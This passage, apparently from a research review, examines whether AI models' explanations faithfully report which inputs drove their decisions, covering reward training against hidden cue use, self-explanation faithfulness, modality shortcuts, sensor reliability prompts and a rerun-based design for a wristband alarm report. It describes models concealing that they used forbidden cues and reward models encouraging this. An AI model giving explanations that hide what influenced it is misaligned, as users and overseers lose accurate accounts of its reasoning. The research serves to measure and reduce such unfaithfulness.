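Across three open-weight models and four image benchmarks, the average score for a whole chain of thought was 55.9%, compared with 46.8% for ordinary chains of thought and 48.1% for ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. On one benchmark of real-world photos, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.5% for one model and changed by less than half a percentage point for the other two. Each chain took 8 to 11 seconds longer to write.

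Some of the gain in the score comes from using the same checkers to prompt the rewriting and to calculate the final score. Human raters confirmed that the helper listed the mentioned objects correctly, but they did not judge whether the rewritten reasoning described the images better. The score also covers only whether objects exist, so the claim that a bicycle is yellow can pass if there is a bicycle of any colour.

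A better checker would not solve the main problem, because it would still pass the wristband's original report, which gave the pulse correctly although the model had acted on the note. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure behavioral faithfulness. They describe a suitable test, which is to remove the cited evidence and see whether the decision changes.

### Rewarding explanations that match measured influence

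Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that scores responses. The reward model receives only the text, so it can't measure whether an explanation is faithful. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) shows how this can encourage a model to hide which inputs it used.

In Math Book, one of the two text-only tasks, the prompt contains an algebra problem, a set of solutions that includes the one for that problem, and an instruction not to use the solutions. Llama-3.1-8B was 18.1 percentage points more accurate with the relevant solution than with an unrelated one, but the share of responses in which it reported using the solutions differed by only 1.6 points. In the other task, BiasQA, the model chooses "he" or "she" for a person whose profession suggests a gender stereotype, and the prompt instructs it not to rely on the stereotype.

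The researchers' remedy has three steps:

1. Run the model again with the forbidden cue removed or replaced.
2. If the answer changes, add a sentence to the original response admitting that the model used the cue.
3. Have the reward model score the response with that sentence attached, and train the language model to prefer the higher-scoring responses.

A stricter version adds the sentence only if the original answer was the one the cue favoured and the new answer is not. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful explanations with the larger of two reward models. An explanation counts as unfaithful if it does not mention the cue and the model gave the favoured answer only when the cue was present.

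| Training | Math Book, single answer | Math Book, majority of 16 | BiasQA, single answer | BiasQA, majority of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| Ordinary reward | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Admission added if the answer changes | 28.3 | 35.2 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| Stricter version | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

The ordinary reward made explanations less faithful on both tasks. The remedy more than reversed this decline on BiasQA but did little on Math Book, probably because the reward model scores correct answers higher and the solutions help the model reach them. In a related experiment, adding the admission to every response was largely ineffective, so measuring influence matters.

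However, this method may teach a model to avoid a cue rather than to report it. Ferreira and colleagues add the admission whether or not the response has already mentioned the cue, so they treat honest responses the same as ones that hide it. Acknowledgments usually became more common, but the number of unfaithful explanations also falls when the model stops using the cue. Avoiding the cue is useful when it is a stereotype, but a model that interprets wristband data shouldn't learn to ignore the pulse.

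Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, reward accurate reporting more directly. They insert a word or phrase into a text prompt, then reward the model's explanation for mentioning the insertion if it changed the model's decision, and for leaving it out if it didn't. In one example, the model has to decide why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If adding "secretly" changes the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", the explanation should mention the secrecy.

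Training two models with 8 billion parameters raised the correlation between whether an insertion influenced the model and whether the model mentioned it from near zero to as much as 0.664. The correlation is 1 if the model mentions exactly the insertions that influenced it and 0 if mention and influence are unrelated. If half the insertions had influenced it, a model could reach 0.664 by mentioning 83% of those and 17% of the others. The best result on an unfamiliar dataset was 0.691, but the skill transferred poorly between neutral insertions and phrases stating a user's opinion.

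Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models became good at this but still struggled to mention the influential insertions in their explanations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains text models to predict the effect of a hint, but a model reporting which modality it used would also need to do so without being asked.

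Nobody seems to have published a test of such a reward for modality reports. The closest multimodal studies reward something else:

- *CogniRoute* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether reasoning about a video cites the sights or sounds that an annotation marks as necessary. A model can earn this reward by citing the right input without using it, much as a driving model can earn a reward for consistency by fitting its reason to its path.
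- *DeFacto* (2025) rewards a vision-language model for answering "Unknown" when the relevant evidence is missing from the image, and penalises even a correct answer given without that evidence. This trains the model to depend on the evidence, not to report whether it did.

Ma and Lin (2026) came closest to a reward for measured influence in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*. They took pairs of music clips with different answers to the same question, such as whether a cello can be heard, and swapped the sound and images between them. They then measured how much the sound and the images each affected the model's preference between the two answers. Their shortcut index is the images' share of the combined effect. It should be zero for a question about sound, but it was about one half in the models they tested.

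Four of their rewards used a judge to score the model's description of what it saw and heard. They fully tested three of these, and all three increased the effect of the image but barely changed the index. For one of them, the judge credited visual descriptions about three times as often as descriptions of sound.

They also designed a reward that a response would earn only if swapping the sound reversed the model's preference and swapping the image did not. They never trained with it, because none of the responses they sampled for 179 prompts would have earned it. They had kept each written response fixed while changing the clip, and the model's preference then depended far more on the text than on the sound or image. Once a model has written that it hears a trumpet, changing the soundtrack may have little effect on its preference. Such a reward would probably work only if the model wrote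 a new response after each swap, as it does in Ferreira and colleagues' method.

Training directly on the swapped clips did work. In this training, the correct answer to a question about sound always matched the sound. On test questions the index fell from 0.559 to 0.224, and when sound and image conflicted, answers matched the sound 13.7 percentage points more often. An explanation such as "I heard a cello" is therefore better justified from a model trained this way, because its answers depend more on the sound. Ma and Lin did not measure whether the model's explanations became more faithful.

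### Telling the model how far to trust a sensor

A language model may accurately report a wrong reading. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) study this in *When Derived Measurements Mislead*, using the kind of optical pulse sensor found in many wristbands. Software uses the sensor's signal to classify the heart rhythm as regular or irregular, and the language model receives only that label and a heart rate. An electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, serves as the reference.

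The researchers set up two kinds of error. In the first, the pulse software reported a regular rhythm but the ECG showed an irregular one, and the language model, Qwen3-8B, accepted the software's label. In the second, the label "regular" was correct, but a history of serious rhythm problems led the model to reject it. The researchers drew the test cases from a group of 187 patients they had kept out of training. They used 300 cases of the first kind, from 44 patients, and 297 of the second, from 97 patients. Because the model made the intended error in every case, the study measures how well these errors can be corrected but not how common they are.

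The correction was a short statement of whether the current rhythm label had high or low reliability, with the estimated probability that it was low. A separate network estimated this probability from the pulse signal alone. One version of the network had ordinary training, and another also learned from ECGs.

A model might correct an error simply because any warning makes it more cautious. To test for this, Guo and colleagues repeated each case with a reliability statement from a different patient. They kept the case, the model's earlier answer and the wording the same. If the model uses the statement as evidence about the current reading, the matched statement should correct more errors than the shuffled one:

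specific effect = share of errors corrected with matched evidence − share corrected with shuffled evidence

In one case of the first kind, the matched statement gave low reliability and the model changed its verdict from "trustworthy" to "suspect". The shuffled statement gave high reliability, and the verdict stayed wrong. The overall results, with gains in percentage points, were:

| Measure | Ordinary training | Training with ECGs | Gain |
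| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading pulse, errors corrected | 40.11% | 44.83% | 4.72 |
| Misleading pulse, specific effect | 21.67 | 26.17 | 4.50 |
| Misleading history, errors corrected | 94.39% | 96.21% | 1.82 |
| Misleading history, specific effect | 15.82 | 22.51 | 6.69 |

The gains of 1.82 to 6.69 points are differences between two sources of reliability evidence. The benefit of having any such evidence was larger, since every case began as an error. Even so, 55.17% of the errors caused by a misleading pulse label remained. Some may have remained because the reliability network rated a bad reading as good.

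When the ECG-trained network's evidence was shuffled between patients, it corrected about 19% of the errors in which the model had trusted an unreliable record and 74% of those in which it had doubted a reliable one (both figures are calculated by subtraction). Greater caution can't explain the 74%, because correcting those errors meant doubting fewer records. A simpler explanation is that most patients' statements are alike. About 76% of the clearly classified test records were reliable and 24% were not. If the borrowed statements came from a similar mix, a model that simply followed them would correct about 24% of the first kind of error and 76% of the second, which is close to the observed rates.

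The evidence also caused some unneeded checks. With the ECG-trained network, the model now called for checks on 3.56% of the reliable readings it had previously accepted without one, compared with 2.89% with the ordinary network. The difference of 0.67 points could be due to chance (95% interval −0.40 to 1.70). At the 3.56% rate, a wristband that produced a reliable reading every four minutes would cause about 13 unneeded checks a day.

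This method only adds text to the prompt, so it is easier to use than the correction for authority inversion, which alters a model's activations. It could support a sentence such as "the sensor reported a regular rhythm, but this reading is unreliable", but it doesn't show whether the reading affected a decision to call for help.

### Writing the report from measured contributions

A report could instead begin with measurements of what each input contributed, and a program or language model could then put them into words. Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, tried a version of this with tables of student data. A statistical model first estimates how much advanced mathematics courses would raise a student's chance of enrolling at a four-year college. A second calculation divides the estimate into contributions. For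 one student, the result in percentage points was:

22.9 − 4.6 − 4.1 + 3.8 + 3.1 − 1.6 + 2.0 = 21.5

The first number is the average effect. The next four are the contributions of the student's school type, mathematics achievement, family background and educational expectations. The −1.6 is an interaction between achievement and school climate, and the last term on the left is the residual, which the listed factors do not explain. The residual is larger than the interaction, so leaving it out would make the explanation look more complete than it is.

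A large language model turned these figures into prose, and automatic checks confirmed that the numbers matched. Pan and colleagues then trained a small language model on the results to produce an estimate, a list of contributions and an explanation by itself. On 1,834 new students, 98.8% of its explanations passed the audit, but the factor it listed as most important matched the statistical model's for only 81% of students. It also recommended the courses to every student, including all 34 for whom the statistical model had recommended against taking them.

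The explanations could pass because the audit compared them with contributions that the small model had itself written. In a simulation with known causes, when the small model had learned from a realistic, imperfect statistical model, about 26% of the factors it cited were irrelevant, but 99.8% of its explanations still passed the check on their numbers. Nobody changed the small model's inputs to test what its own estimates depended on. A report can be faithful only if its measurements come from the model that makes the decision.

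### A report for the wristband alarm

The wristband's designers could measure those contributions by rerunning the alarm model with plain prompts, a method Javadov and colleagues used to test explanations. The system would call for help first, so the reruns would not delay the call. It would then run the same model on every combination of the pulse, motion and note, each time in a new context and with a prompt that asks only for a decision. A separate program would write the report, so a request for an explanation could not alter the decision.

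The table shows invented results for three evenings. The first fits the original alarm, in which the model acted on the note.

| Inputs in the run | First evening | Second evening | Third evening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Pulse | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Motion | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Note | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Pulse and motion | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
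| Pulse and note | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Motion and note | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| All three | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

Javadov and colleagues' attribution rule looks for single inputs that reproduce the full decision. With three inputs, the program should look for the smallest combinations that do so. It should also list any input whose removal stops the alarm. The three reports would be:

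- First evening: "Your note was enough to raise the alarm. Without it, the pulse and motion readings would not have done so."
- Second evening: "Your note raised the alarm together with a reading from either sensor. The note alone would not have been enough."
- Third evening: "Your note was enough to raise the alarm. The pulse and motion readings together would also have been enough."

The program could add the pulse of 140 from the recording but could not name the pulse as the cause on the first evening.

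Testing all subsets of n inputs takes 2ⁿ model calls, including the original decision. Running the model once with every input and once with each input left out takes n + 1 calls. With three inputs, that is 4 calls instead of 8, and with twenty, it is 21 instead of 1,048,576.

The quicker method, leaving out one input at a time, uses only the last four rows of the table. Those rows are identical for the first two evenings, so they can't show whether the note was enough by itself. On the third evening, the alarm stays on whichever input is removed, so no input appears to matter. Ma and Lin similarly point out that swapping one input measures its effect only for the particular state of the others. Agarwal also argues that a multimodal explanation should be testable for both sufficiency and necessity, and leaving out one input tests only necessity.

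A compromise is to add a run with each input alone and one with no inputs, for a total of 2n + 2 calls. With three inputs, this covers every combination. With eight, it takes 18 calls but could miss that two sensors together raise the alarm, if neither does so alone and the note is also enough by itself.

These counts assume that the model always gives the same decision for the same inputs. If it doesn't, each combination needs several runs, and the report should give frequencies instead of a plain yes or no. Ten runs of each combination would take 80 calls for the wristband. A statement about the pulse's reliability would count as a fourth input and double the number of combinations.

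Claims about changed values require further runs. To report that "at a pulse of 70 there would still have been an alarm", the system has to run with a pulse of 70 and the original motion and note, not just with the pulse removed. Each new value takes one more call, and the result applies only to that value combined with those other inputs.

The program should leave out any claim about which word in the note mattered or why the model gave the pulse little weight, because these reruns test neither.
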